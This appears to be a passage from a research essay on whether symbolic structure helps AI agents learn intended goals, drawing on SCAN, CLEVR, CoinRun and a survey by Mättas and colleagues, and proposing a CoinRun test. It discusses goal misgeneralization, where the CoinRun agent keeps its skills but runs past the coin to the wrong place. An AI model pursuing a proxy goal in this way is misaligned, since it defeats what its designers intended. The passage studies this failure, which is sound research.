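Training a neural agent on games with an invisible opponent could also stop it from relying on the wrong clue. This would be like adding "jump" commands to SCAN's training set, and would be a fair comparison for removing the concept by hand. Editing a SCoBot should be quicker if someone knows what to remove, but training on varied games might also stop an agent from relying on clues that nobody has spotted.

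### From ability to values

SCAN, CLEVR and CLUTRR measure ability, but their results also bear on safety rules. A shield should check its ten-thousandth action as exactly as its first, just as the right rules kept working on longer inputs. It also needs correct symbols, as a rule for counting cubes does. When a symbol is missing, the system may stop, as most of Zhu and colleagues' programs did on photographs from a new dataset. Stopping is often the better way for a safety system to fail, because it alerts people that something is wrong.

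High scores on these benchmarks are much weaker evidence about a system's goals than about its abilities. The CoinRun agent's abilities carried over to the altered levels, and it used them to reach the wrong place. If symbolic structure had made the agent better at jumping over unfamiliar obstacles, it would have run past the coin more reliably.

The benchmarks also have a known set of rules that produces the right answers, and human values do not. Designers could build CLEVR's rules into an executor, but no one can write such a program for what people want. People disagree, and they make exceptions in surprising cases, such as the vehicle stopped on the tracks. Written rules work best where people already agree on what counts as a violation, as with memory errors or a maximum temperature.

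Mättas and colleagues label each claim in their survey as measured, formally proved within a stated scope, only claimed, or not evaluated. The software proofs count as formally proved, and the results for the corrected Pong agents count as measured. Neither result shows that structured systems learn the intended goal more often than neural ones do when nobody corrects them.

A direct test could use CoinRun. Two agents would train on the same levels with the same rewards. One would use objects, relations and learned rules, and the other would be an ordinary network. Both would get equally good information about what is on the screen, and the researchers would not write the goal into either agent or remove any concepts. They would then move the coin and count how often each agent went to it.
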